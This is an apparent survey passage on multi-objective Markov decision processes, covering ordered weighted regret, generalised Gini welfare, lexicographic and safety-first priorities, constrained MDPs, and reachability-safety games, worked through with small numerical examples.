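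An ordinary MDP solver finds that policy, and it can be deterministic, so the bound also limits the loss from using only deterministic policies. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 1.8. In the two-state example, starting in state 1, ba and bb both have the highest total, 6. Their OWRs are 2.7 and 1.9, which are 1.62 and 1.14 times the randomised optimum of 5/3. With many objectives, the bound is useful only if w₁ is close to 1/n. For example, with 20 objectives and w₁ = 0.5, the factor is 10.

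Baak and colleagues also show that if w₁ stays constant while the number of objectives K grows, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a path whose ordered average is within a factor of about log K of the lowest. This assumes that not every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial.

### Why the weights must decrease

Decreasing weights are needed for efficient computation as well as fairness. Baak and colleagues prove that minimising an ordered average with increasing weights is strongly NP-hard even over a polytope, where linear programming would otherwise apply.

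Their proof carries over to MDPs with randomised policies. It starts from the strongly NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of logical clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", can be set so that at least r clauses are unsatisfied. The MDP moves at random to one of several states, one for each variable, where the policy chooses "true" or "false". Each clause has its own objective, which loses reward whenever the policy makes a choice that satisfies the clause.

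If no clause contains both a variable and its negation, each objective can reach zero loss on its own, so its regret equals its expected loss. When the r smallest regrets each have weight 1/r and the others have weight 0, the score is zero if and only if at least r objectives have no regret, which requires a policy that leaves at least r clauses unsatisfied. Randomising does not help, because any chance of satisfying a clause makes its regret positive. Even an approximation algorithm would decide whether such a policy exists, because it would have to return a score of zero whenever zero is possible.

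With a fixed number of objectives, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any weights by solving one linear program for each possible order of the regrets.

### The generalised Gini criterion

Much recent work on fair reinforcement learning uses the generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the objectives' values and gives the smallest the largest weight. Applying this welfare to a value vector minus the ideal point gives −OWR. The two criteria therefore agree whenever all objectives have the same ideal value, and may disagree otherwise. From state 1 of the two-state example, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, maximising the generalised Gini welfare gives (7/3, 7/3), while minimising OWR gives (4/3, 13/3).

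With equal weights the criterion is the average, and with a first weight close to 1 it is nearly the minimum. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) lists the weights that correspond to the classic Gini index of inequality, which for two objectives are 3/4 and 1/4. The criterion then equals the average multiplied by (1 − Gini index). For example, (1, 3) has an average of 2 and a Gini index of 1/4, so it scores 1.5. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) applies the criterion to recommendation systems, with one set of weights for the users and another for the items they see.

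Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted standard learning algorithms to this criterion, including methods that adjust a policy in small steps to increase its expected reward. Their version of these methods estimates how a step would change each objective's value, sorts the objectives by their current values, and combines the changes using the sorted weights, so the objective that is currently worst off has the most influence on the next step. In principle, the same method would work for OWR with the objectives sorted by regret, but the learner would first have to estimate the ideal point.

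They tested the algorithms on a model of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, and on traffic lights and a data centre with 16 hosts. The adapted algorithms had higher generalised Gini scores than the originals in all three settings, but lost a limited amount of average reward in the first two. Their adaptation of Q-learning optimises the expected welfare of single runs, which is a lower bound on the intended criterion. It did well on the species model, but on the harder traffic problem it did worse than a method that can learn randomised policies.

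Tu and colleagues found a case where fairness does not reduce total value. They consider N identical processes, such as machines that need repair, which compete for a limited resource. If a policy favours some machines over others, assigning the machines to its roles at random, once at the start, gives every machine the same expected value without changing the total. No other vector with that total has a higher generalised Gini welfare than this equal one. So, whatever the weights, a policy that maximises average value among policies that treat identical machines alike also maximises the welfare. The machines have identical ideal values, so the same policy also has the lowest OWR.

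Symmetry also makes the model much smaller. Ten machines, each in one of five conditions, have almost ten million joint states. If the machines are interchangeable, only the number in each condition matters, which leaves 1,001 states.

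## Lexicographic objectives

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives by importance, and no gain in a lower-ranked objective makes up for any loss in a higher-ranked one, whereas a weighted sum or OWR can let a large gain in one objective make up for a small loss in another. With discounted rewards, this strict ranking keeps the computation easy, because solving one ordinary MDP per objective gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

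One value vector is lexicographically greater than another if it has the larger number in the first component where they differ. For example, (3, 1) is greater than (2, 100), and (3, 2) is greater than (3, 1). A policy is lexicographically optimal from a given start if no policy has a lexicographically greater value vector from there. Such a policy is also Pareto-optimal, because a dominating vector is always lexicographically greater. All lexicographically optimal policies from that start have the same value vector, because one of any two different vectors is greater.

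In the two-state example, if objective 1 comes first, the policy ab is optimal from both states. It earns (3, 1) from state 1 and (2, 2) from state 2, and no policy earns more of objective 1 from either state. If objective 2 comes first, ba is optimal from both states, earning (0, 6) from state 1 and (0, 4) from state 2. From state 1, these two policies are the ends of the Pareto front. Neither ranking selects bb, which earns (1, 5) from state 1, although maximizing the weighted sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 does.

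### Where strict priorities come from

Expected utility theory studies choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person maximises the expected value of a single number, called utility, exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
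- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, a person still maximises expected utility, but utility is a vector and the person compares expected vectors lexicographically. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof that builds the vector one entry at a time. The first step finds a utility that never ranks the worse of two lotteries higher. This utility may tie lotteries that the person does not consider equal, so the next step finds a utility to rank those, and so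 on. Each step leaves fewer ways for tied lotteries to differ, so n outcomes need at most n − 1 utilities.

The utilities are not unique. Adding ten times the first utility to the second does not change any comparison, because the second matters only when the first is tied.

Blume and colleagues describe an early application by John Chipman to investment. The investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then, among portfolios with equal probabilities of ruin, maximises expected wealth. No single utility expresses these preferences, because no amount of money would make the investor accept even a slightly higher probability of ruin.

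Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's theorem to decision processes, where an outcome is a sequence of events. They add an axiom called memorylessness. Putting the same event in front of two possible futures must either leave the preference between them unchanged or, if the event ends everything that matters, make them equally good. The utility vector of an event e followed by a sequence τ then has the form

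u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ),

where r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that plays the part of a discount factor. Its diagonal entries are positive and discount each utility separately. Entries below the diagonal add multiples of higher-ranked utilities to lower-ranked ones, and entries above it are zero. For an event that ends everything, Γ(e) is the zero matrix.

A further axiom makes Γ(e) an ordinary constant discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, the axiom requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries for any event e and any futures τ₁ and τ₂. The first gives e followed by τ₁ with probability 2/3 and τ₂ alone with probability 1/3, and the second swaps τ₁ and τ₂. This gives the model used above, which compares policies lexicographically by their vectors of discounted totals.

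According to the theorem, a finite number of utilities is enough, but its axioms do not guarantee this. Blume and colleagues point out that infinitely many outcomes may need infinitely many levels, and the outcomes here are sequences of events, of which there are infinitely many. Suppose an event can happen any number of times, and a person cares first about the probability that it never happens, then about the probability that it happens exactly once, then exactly twice, and so on. These preferences satisfy all the axioms, including memorylessness, but no finite vector represents them.

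### An infinitely bad outcome

Shakerinava and colleagues avoid this problem with a condition that leads to exactly two utilities. They assume that one outcome, such as a critical safety failure, is infinitely bad. Under their Safety First axiom, any lottery with a positive probability of this outcome is worse than every lottery without it.

Safety First violates continuity. Let p and q be safe lotteries with p better than q. Since q is safe, it is better than the unsafe outcome, so continuity requires some mixture of p and the unsafe outcome to be as good as q. But any mixture that gives the unsafe outcome positive probability is worse than q, and the only other mixture is p itself, which is better than q.

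If the other axioms hold, and continuity holds among safe lotteries, each safe outcome has a utility vector (0, x), where x is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has the vector (−1, 0). The person therefore first compares lotteries by their probability of staying safe, and uses expected utility only when those probabilities are equal.

For sequences, suppose an event gives reward r and the future after it has utility vector (−f, v), where f is the probability of ending unsafe. If the event does not end the process, the whole sequence has the vector

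(−f, (1 − f) r + γv).

The backup does not discount the probability of failure, and it counts future reward only in runs that stay safe. With r = 2, f = 0.1, v = 4 and γ = 0.5, the result is (−f, r + γ(1 − f)v) = (−0.1, 3.8).

In an example by Shakerinava and colleagues, a process has four steps left, and leaving certain states carries a 10% probability of an unsafe outcome. From one state, the best policy goes left because that route is safer, even though a high reward lies to the right. From another state, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right for the larger reward.

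### Solving one objective at a time

With discounted rewards, the following procedure finds a lexicographically optimal policy.

1. Solve the ordinary MDP for objective 1. In each state, keep only the actions that attain the maximum in Bellman's equation.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP for objective 2 using only those actions, and again keep only the ones that attain the maximum.
3. Continue through the remaining objectives in order.

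Any policy that uses only the actions left at the end is optimal from every state. In the two-state example with objective 1 first, step 1 leaves only action a in state 1 and action b in state 2, so objective 2 does not affect the choice of policy.

Adding an action c in state 1 that gives reward (1.5, 1) and stays in state 1 creates a tie. The best total for objective 1 from state 1 is 3, and c attains it because 1.5 + 0.5 · 3 = 3. Step 1 therefore keeps both a and c, although a gives more of objective 1 immediately. In step 2, a gives 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1 of objective 2, while playing c forever gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The procedure selects c, and the value vector improves from (3, 1) to (3, 2).

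The procedure never discards an optimal policy. A policy's shortfall from the best value of an objective is the expected discounted sum of the losses of its actions (see the section on ordered weighted regret). No loss is negative, so the shortfall is zero exactly when the policy takes only zero-loss actions, which are the ones step 1 keeps. Step 2 therefore solves an ordinary MDP whose policies are all those optimal for objective 1, including those that randomise or use memory.

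The same argument applies to the matrices Γ(e). By step 2, every remaining policy earns the same total of objective 1 from each state, so the multiples of objective 1 that Γ(e) adds to objective 2 are fixed amounts that the procedure can treat as part of the reward. Shakerinava and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that every finite lexicographic MDP has a uniformly optimal stationary deterministic policy, provided the diagonal entries of Γ(e) are below 1.

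This condition excludes their own Safety First model, in which the probability of failure has a multiplier of 1. The conclusion still holds for that model if the multiplier for the second utility is below 1. Let f(s) be the lowest possible probability of ever failing from state s. If a policy uses only actions that attain this minimum, the expected value of f at the state reached after any number of steps is f(s). Since f is 1 once the process has failed, the probability of having failed by any step is at most f(s). The policy therefore attains the minimum, and step 2 can proceed as usual. Other undiscounted goals, such as eventually reaching a target, need more care and are discussed in the next section.

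Deterministic policies are enough in much more general settings. Main and Randour prove that if all expected payoffs are finite, then for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one, possibly with memory, that is lexicographically at least as good. A randomised policy's payoff vector is an average of deterministic policies' vectors. If the average were lexicographically greater than all of them, none could exceed it in objective 1, so almost all would have to equal it there. The same would then follow for objective 2 and so on, so almost all the vectors would equal the average, which is a contradiction. The result fails for infinite payoffs. In the earlier stopping process, tossing a coin at each step earns an infinite expected payoff, while every deterministic policy earns a finite one.

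With n objectives, the procedure takes at most as long as solving n ordinary MDPs, each no larger than the one before, so it runs in polynomial time. Zhong and Ye (2026) report in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that strongly polynomial methods for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor have existed since 2005.

The procedure also works for objectives that are not sums. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first minimises the expected value of the largest single cost in a run. It adds the largest cost so far to the state, solves that problem, and then optimises the other objectives using only the actions that are left. It can also keep actions within a small slack of the best, which changes the problem as the next section describes.

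### The contrast with constrained MDPs

Step 2 is a constrained MDP because it maximises objective 2 while keeping objective 1 at its maximum. The occupancy measures that attain this maximum form a face of the polytope of all occupancy measures, and the corners of that face correspond to deterministic policies. A bound on objective 1 below its maximum cuts through the polytope and can create new corners, which correspond to randomised policies.

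In the two-state example started from state 1, requiring a value of at least 3 for objective 1 leaves only ab. Requiring at least 2 makes (2, 3) the best vector, and a policy must choose a and b with equal probability in state 1 to achieve it. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, so one extra action is enough here.

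The best policy for a constrained MDP can also depend on where the process starts. Suppose objective 1 must be at least 1. From state 1, the best policy is bb, which always plays b in state 2 and is worth (1, 5). From state 2, the best policy mixes a and b evenly and is worth (1, 3). No stationary policy is optimal from both states. In the left–right example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the best stationary policy moves with probability 2/3 if the process starts on the left with probability 0.6, and with probability 1/4 if it starts there with probability 0.8.

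A policy that remembers its starting state could be optimal from every start, but finding it means solving a separate problem for each one. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore estimate how much the best value can change without solving the problem again. For any weight λ ≥ 0, the best value of (objective 2 + λ × objective 1), minus λ times the bound on objective 1, is an upper limit on objective 2. Solving the problem for one start gives a λ that makes this limit exact for that start, and the same λ gives an upper limit for every other start. Of the three methods they tested, this one gave the tightest limits.

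In the example with a bound of 1, any multiplier between 1 and 2 gives a limit equal to the true optimum from state 1. From state 2, a multiplier of 1 gives a limit of 3, the true optimum, but a multiplier of 2 gives 4, so the limit can be loose even in a small problem.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace the contrast to the axioms. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, while constrained preferences also violate independence. For example, if objective 1 must be at least 1, (2, 2) is better than (0, 4), which breaks the bound. Independence then requires (2, 2) to remain better after we mix each vector equally with (2, 2). But the mixtures are (2, 2) and (1, 3), which both meet the bound, and (1, 3) is better because it has more of objective 2.

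Dynamic programming can fail under constraints on long-run behaviour, even for a single starting state. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from each state it reaches. Constraints that apply to each run separately do not cause this problem.

### Replacing the order with a single reward

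A single number can replace a lexicographic order for some purposes, but no real-valued function represents the whole order if the components can be any real numbers. Suppose a function f represented the order on pairs. For each x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so some rational number lies between f(x, 0) and f(x, 1). If y > x, then f(y, 0) > f(x, 1), so different values of x give different rational numbers. But there are more real numbers than rational ones, so f cannot exist.

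*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on robot motion, points out, however, that a large enough weight on the first component reproduces the lexicographic order exactly when both components are bounded whole numbers. For example, if both lie between 0 and 99, 100 times the first plus the second ranks every pair correctly.

For one fixed finite MDP, a large enough weight on objective 1 also selects a lexicographically optimal policy, even if the rewards are not whole numbers. A lemma in the reinforcement learning paper *VSPO* (2026) gives the threshold. Each alternative that earns less of objective 1 has a ratio, which is its advantage in objective 2 divided by its shortfall in objective 1. The weight must exceed the largest of these ratios. In the two-state example, ab earns (3, 1) from state 1, which gives the following ratios.

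| Alternative to ab | Advantage in objective 2 | Shortfall in objective 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa, worth (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bb, worth (1, 5) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ba, worth (0, 6) | 5 | 3 | 5/3 |

Any weight above 2 therefore makes ab the best policy from state 1. This remains true when randomised policies are included, because their vectors are averages of these four. From state 2, any weight above 1 is enough.

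The threshold depends on units. If objective 2 is a time and we switch from hours to minutes, every ratio grows by a factor of 60, and the weight must exceed 120. The lexicographic optimum stays the same, because changing units does not affect which of two vectors is larger in any component.

Zhong and Ye merge a long list of ranked objectives in a linear program into one weighted objective. They bound how large any objective can be and how small a nonzero difference in its value between two corners can be, then choose a weight W so large that all the lower objectives together cannot outweigh the smallest possible difference in a higher one. The number of digits in W is polynomial in the input length, and the same reasoning works for the corners of an MDP's occupancy polytope.

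A weight of that size can still cause rounding errors. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 for objective 2 now and a reward of 1 for objective 1 after 50 steps. At γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth about 10⁻¹⁵, so the weight on objective 1 must exceed about 10¹⁵. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding would remove most of the information about objective 2. Solving one objective at a time avoids this because it never adds the two together.

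A weight that yields the optimal policy may still rank other policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward reproduces the lexicographic ranking of all policies, even in one fixed MDP, unless the objectives rank all policies identically, in exactly opposite order, or as equal.

In the two-state example, one policy earns (2, 3) and another, which plays a in state 1 and b with probability 0.01 in state 2, earns (2.01, 1.99). The second vector is lexicographically greater, but its weighted sum is larger only if the weight on objective 1 is more than 101 times the weight on objective 2. As the probability of b in state 2 approaches 0, the required ratio grows without limit.

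Skalse and Abate study the whole ranking of policies because algorithms for complex environments rarely find the exact optimum, so the reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly. They consider the question trivial if only the optimum matters, because for any stationary deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. One such reward gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action.

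The required weight also depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1,000 for an unsafe outcome before knowing the environment. If an action gives a reward of 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being unsafe, its expected penalty is only 0.1, so a policy that maximises the total takes it. With a larger penalty, the same problem occurs when failures are rarer. Shakerinava and colleagues need vector rewards because they want a reward that works in every environment, but they acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

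### The cost of strict priority

With objective 1 first, any gain in objective 1, however small, outweighs any loss in objective 2. For instance, if state 2 of the two-state example had another action with reward (1.001, −100) that stays in state 2, playing a and then this action forever would earn (3.001, −100) from state 1. This policy would beat ab, which earns (3, 1), so the order would give up 101 units of objective 2 for 0.001 units of objective 1. If the new action's reward in objective 1 were 0.999 instead, the optimal value would again be (3, 1). A small error in estimating one reward can therefore change the optimal policy and cause a large change in objective 2.

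Economists usually assume that a person would give up some of one good for enough of another, and continuity formalizes this assumption. Blume and colleagues report the opposing view that theorists adopted continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. But even people who put safety first accept small risks, such as the risk of driving to a restaurant.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of planning a path to a target when the shortest route crosses a dangerous region. Penalizing danger, or limiting it to a positive amount, can give a path that cuts through part of the region. The lexicographic path, which minimizes danger before length, goes around the region, as does a path with a danger limit of zero. When some danger is unavoidable, no path meets a limit of zero, but the lexicographic order still selects the least dangerous path, however long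 it is. If a robot can avoid all risk only by never moving, the lexicographic optimum is to stay still.

Lower-ranked objectives matter only when actions tie on the higher-ranked ones. If the rewards for objective 1 come from a continuous distribution, for example because they were estimated from noisy data, two actions almost never tie exactly. Step 1 then leaves one action in each state, so the other objectives have no effect. Ties are common when objective 1 records something discrete, such as whether an accident happens, because many actions may carry the same risk or none.

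Shakerinava and colleagues state that lexicographic objectives are "only appropriate in settings where objectives cannot be traded off", and that such settings may be less common in practice. They suggest using them, for example, to prioritize keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, over any other goal. A more everyday use is to prioritize reaching a destination over saving time. Many routes tie on the first goal, and the second decides between them.

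## When lexicographic optimisation becomes hard

The layered procedure takes one objective at a time and discards actions that lower the best achievable value for that objective. This works with discounted rewards because any policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal. Without discounting, such a policy may not be optimal, even when the only objective is to reach a single target. Suppose a policy can either wait or walk to a target one step away. The target is just as reachable after waiting, so the procedure keeps both actions, which allows a policy that always waits and never reaches the target.

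### Goals to reach and dangers to avoid

Keeping the useless action does no harm until a lower-ranked objective rewards waiting. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, give an example in which the first objective is to reach a target and the second is to avoid danger. In one state, the policy has three actions:

- Waiting leads back to the same state without danger.
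- The rash action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each, and both are dangerous.
- The careful action leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a side room, from which the process ends in danger or in safety with equal probability.

The careful action is best, with value (1/2, 1/4). But waiting preserves the 1/2 chance of reaching the target, so step 1 keeps all three actions. Step 2 then selects waiting for ever, which is perfectly safe but never reaches the target, so its value is (0, 1).

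Chatterjee and colleagues repair the procedure by requiring the policy to reach a final state. A state is final if it is a target, or if the policy can no longer reach the target from it without sacrificing something more important. When reaching a target ends the process, a stationary deterministic policy is lexicographically optimal exactly when it takes no losing action and reaches a final state with probability 1. Before optimising safety, the algorithm weights each final state by the best probability of staying safe from there. It then maximises the expected weight of the final state reached. In the example, the target and the dead end have weight 0 and the side room has weight 1/2. The careful action has an expected weight of 1/4, while waiting has 0 because it never reaches a final state.

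If every final state has weight 0, waiting forever earns the same as reaching one, so a solver may return a policy that never reaches one. Adding 1 to every weight fixes this, because reaching a final state then always earns more than waiting.

### Several goals and the memory they need

If the process continues after reaching a goal, an optimal policy may need memory. Suppose a hall has two doors. The left door leads to goal 1, in a room with no exit. The right door leads to goal 2 and then back to the hall. Goal 1 ranks first, but the best policy goes right and then left, which reaches both goals and has value (1, 1). A stationary policy that goes right with probability p has value (1, p) if p is below 1, and (0, 1) if p is 1. Stationary policies can therefore come as close to (1, 1) as desired but never reach it.

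Chatterjee and colleagues divide such problems into stages, one for each set of objectives that are still open. When the process enters a goal or a forbidden state, the policy moves to the stage for the remaining objectives. The algorithm solves the stages with the fewest objectives first and uses their values as weights in the stages with more. With n objectives there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 stages, and the policy must remember the current one.

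Their model is a stochastic game, which is an MDP where an opponent chooses the action in some states. They prove that 2ⁿ − 1 memory settings are always enough and sometimes necessary. The lower bound comes from games without chance, in which the opponent forces the player to remember which goals are left.

Random transitions can also force a policy to use exponential memory. Suppose a coin toss for each of n goals decides whether the process visits it. The process then visits n counters. At counter i, the policy can either visit goal i or take a ticket that wins a prize with probability 1/2. Every goal ranks above the prize. Until it wins the prize, the best policy takes a ticket at exactly those counters whose goals it has already visited, so it must remember every toss when it reaches the first counter. This requires 2ⁿ memory settings for n + 1 objectives. With ten objectives, a single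 decision-maker can therefore need 512 settings, about half the general limit of 1,023.

The presence of an opponent also affects the computational bounds for deciding whether the best value vector is lexicographically at least a given vector.

| | With an opponent | Single decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of objectives | PSPACE-hard; in NEXPTIME and coNEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard; solvable in exponential time |
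| Fixed number of objectives | In NP and coNP | Solvable in polynomial time |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time, and coNEXPTIME is the corresponding class for "no" answers. For games, the evidence is a stationary policy for each stage. One player's policies can support a "yes" answer and the other's a "no" answer, and fixing either player's policies leaves an ordinary MDP to check. With a single decision-maker, the layered method can solve every stage directly, so no such evidence is needed.

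The PSPACE-hardness carries over from MDPs without priorities. A policy can visit every goal with probability 1 exactly when the best value vector is (1, 1, …, 1), whatever the order of the objectives. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether polynomial memory is enough. The obstacle is that the best value depends on exponentially many stages, so writing it down may take exponentially many digits.

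Many stages never arise in practice. The largest test was a game with 1.4 million states, in which an intruder must avoid an observer, leave a grid and find a precious item, in that order of importance. The program solved four of the seven possible stages in 281 seconds, compared with 172 seconds for solving the three objectives separately.

Visiting every goal infinitely often is easier than visiting each of them once. *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen et al., 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for MDPs with any number of ranked objectives of this kind. If the process can stay in a region for ever and reach any of its states from any other, a policy that moves at random within the region visits every goal there infinitely often, without recording which goals are left. Randomisation or memory is needed only inside such regions.

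### Speed among the most reliable policies

A lower-ranked objective can also depend on whether the policy achieves a higher-ranked one. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that crosses slippery ice to a target and may fall into holes. The first objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the target, and the second is to minimise the average number of steps in successful runs. If failed runs counted, the average would be infinite whenever the robot could fall into a hole.

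Counting steps only until the robot falls would not help. Suppose two routes each succeed with probability 1/2. The first takes 5 steps if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, and the second takes 2 steps if it succeeds and 6 if it fails. The layered procedure would choose the first route, because it averages 3 steps over all runs and the second averages 4. But the second route is better over successful runs, where it averages 2 steps and the first averages 5.

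Busatto-Gaston and colleagues solve the problem in two stages:

1. Compute V(s), the best probability of reaching the target from each state s. Remove the states where V is zero and the actions that lower V on average.
2. Replace each remaining transition probability P(s, a, s′) by P(s, a, s′) V(s′)/V(s), and minimise the expected number of steps in the new MDP.

The new probabilities sum to 1 because the remaining actions preserve V on average. Along a successful run, the ratios cancel and leave only a division by V at the start, since V is 1 at the target. V at the start is the probability of success, so the run's new probability is its original probability conditioned on success.

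For example, suppose the first step leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. From X, the robot is certain to succeed after one more step. From Y, it succeeds after four more steps with probability 1/2. V is 1 at X, 1/2 at Y and 3/4 at the start. The new probabilities of X and Y are 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected number of steps is 1 + 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 3. The original probabilities would give 3.5, because they put too much weight on Y, where half the runs fail.

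This correction relies on the strict ranking, because the divisor depends on the probability of success, which is the same for every policy that is optimal for the first objective. The method also handles useless waiting, because a policy that waits for ever takes infinitely many steps in the new MDP. Both stages take polynomial time, and existing software can solve them.

On one grid, the policy that the program Storm returned for the first objective alone took 345 steps on average, while the two-stage method found an equally reliable policy that took 34. Across 100 random grids, Storm's policy took at least ten times as many steps as the two-stage policy in 69% of cases and at least a thousand times as many in 23%. Storm was not set to minimise steps, so these results show how much the number of steps can vary among policies that tie on the first objective.

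Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use a similar method to maximise the probability of staying safe and then the average reward in safe runs. Removing every action that lowers the best achievable probability of staying safe leaves exactly the policies that are optimal for safety. This works because any unsafe run becomes unsafe at some finite step, so a policy cannot reduce its probability of staying safe merely by waiting.

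### When only the worst cost counts

Some costs do not add up over time. When a robot squeezes through a gap, only the tightest moment may matter. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* ranks the expected largest cost of a run above ordinary total costs.

Bellman's equation fails for the largest cost because the best action depends on the costs already incurred. Suppose a robot can take one route that costs 4 for certain or another that costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. If it has incurred no cost so far, the second route is better because its expected maximum is 3. If it has already incurred a cost of 5, the first route is better because the maximum stays at 5, while the second route raises the expected maximum to 5.5.

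Adding the largest cost so far to the state makes the equation hold again. If a cost can take d different values, each state needs at most d + 1 copies, so the running time remains polynomial. Tracking a running total instead could require exponentially many copies. But each further worst-case objective needs its own recorded maximum, so m of them can multiply the number of states by (d + 1)ᵐ.

Looping is again a problem, because after a step that costs 30, the robot can take any number of steps costing 30 or less without raising its largest cost. The paper sets a limit of 200 steps and assigns a cost of one million for missing it. In its grid world, with costs of 20, 30 and 90, tracking the step count and the largest cost so far requires up to 804 copies of each cell, not counting the record of the robot's mission.

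The charge also does not make arrival a strict priority. Lowering the probability of missing the limit by 1 in 10,000 is worth 100, which exceeds the difference of 60 between the largest cost and the next largest, but a small enough reduction is worth less than 60. The trick of adding 1 to every weight suggests a simpler remedy, which is to reward the policy with C minus its largest cost when it arrives and nothing if it never arrives, where C is greater than every possible cost. If arrival with probability 1 is possible from every state, the best policy achieves it, and the state needs no step counter.

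### When staying pays without limit

The discounted case also relies on finite expected payoffs. Main and Randour show that without this condition, the only lexicographically optimal policies may be randomised. In their example, a policy can stay in the starting state, earning 1 each time, or move to a target where it earns nothing. The first objective is the probability of reaching the target, and the second is the undiscounted total reward.

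A deterministic policy that stays r times and then leaves is worth (1, r), and one that never leaves is worth (0, ∞). No deterministic policy is optimal, because staying once more improves on (1, r). But a randomised policy can earn (1, ∞) by tossing a fair coin after the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on stay, and leaving at the first heads. Its expected total is infinite for the same reason as in the earlier stopping process, and its probability of never leaving is zero.

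This policy also needs unlimited memory to count its steps. If a policy with finite memory leaves with probability 1, its expected leaving time is finite, so its expected total is finite.

Discounting only the second objective makes the payoffs finite, but then there may be no best policy. At γ = 0.5, staying r times and then leaving is worth (1, 2 − 2¹⁻ʳ). These values approach (1, 2) as r grows, but no policy achieves it, because a policy that stays for ever never reaches the target. Main and Randour's theorem for finite payoffs still applies, but it does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

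### Slack for estimated models

Everything so far assumes that software can detect ties, but estimated values rarely tie exactly. In the two-state example, the extra action c, which earns (1.5, 1) and stays in state 1, ties with a on objective 1 and raises the best value from (3, 1) to (3, 2). If c's first reward is measured as 1.499, the layered procedure discards c, and the value for objective 2 falls from 2 to 1.

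The usual remedy is to keep every action whose loss is within a margin η. A margin of 0.01 would keep c. But a policy that loses η at every step loses η/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100η at γ = 0.99. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) therefore sets the margin per action to (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the allowed total loss. The worst-case-cost algorithm also allows a margin but has no discounting, so over 200 steps the total loss could reach 200 times the margin.

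A margin per action limits the loss on objective 1 but may leave much of the allowance unused. In the original two-state example, without c, playing b in state 1 loses 2 units of objective 1, and playing a in state 2 loses 1. Suppose we allow a total loss of 1, which gives a margin of 0.5 per action.

| Rule | Best value from state 1 |
|---|---|
| Strict order | (3, 1) |
| Margin of 0.5 per action | (3, 1) |
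| Total loss of at most 1, deterministic stationary policies | (2, 2) |
| Total loss of at most 1, randomised policies | (2, 3) |

The margin excludes both losing actions, so it changes nothing. Limiting the total loss directly does better, but that makes the problem a constrained MDP, with the drawbacks described earlier. With a margin per action, each step is still an ordinary MDP. *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) recommends the constrained formulation for its stronger guarantees, but reports that the margin method performs well in practice.

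The allowance has to be measured from the best achievable value. If we instead ignored differences of up to 0.5 whenever we compared two policies, the comparisons could form a cycle. For example, (2.6, 2) would beat (3, 1) and (2.2, 3) would beat (2.6, 2), but (3, 1) would beat (2.2, 3).

Another option is a threshold, above which further gains in objective 1 do not count. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) uses such thresholds. If the threshold is achievable, this too is a constrained MDP, so choosing actions state by state can fail. In state 2 of the two-state example, with a threshold of 1, always playing b is worth (2, 2). Playing a once and then always b gives (1, 3), which still meets the threshold and looks better, so policy iteration switches to a. But always playing a gives (0, 4), which misses the threshold. Playing b once and then always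 a gives (1, 3), so policy iteration would switch back to b and keep alternating between the two policies for ever.

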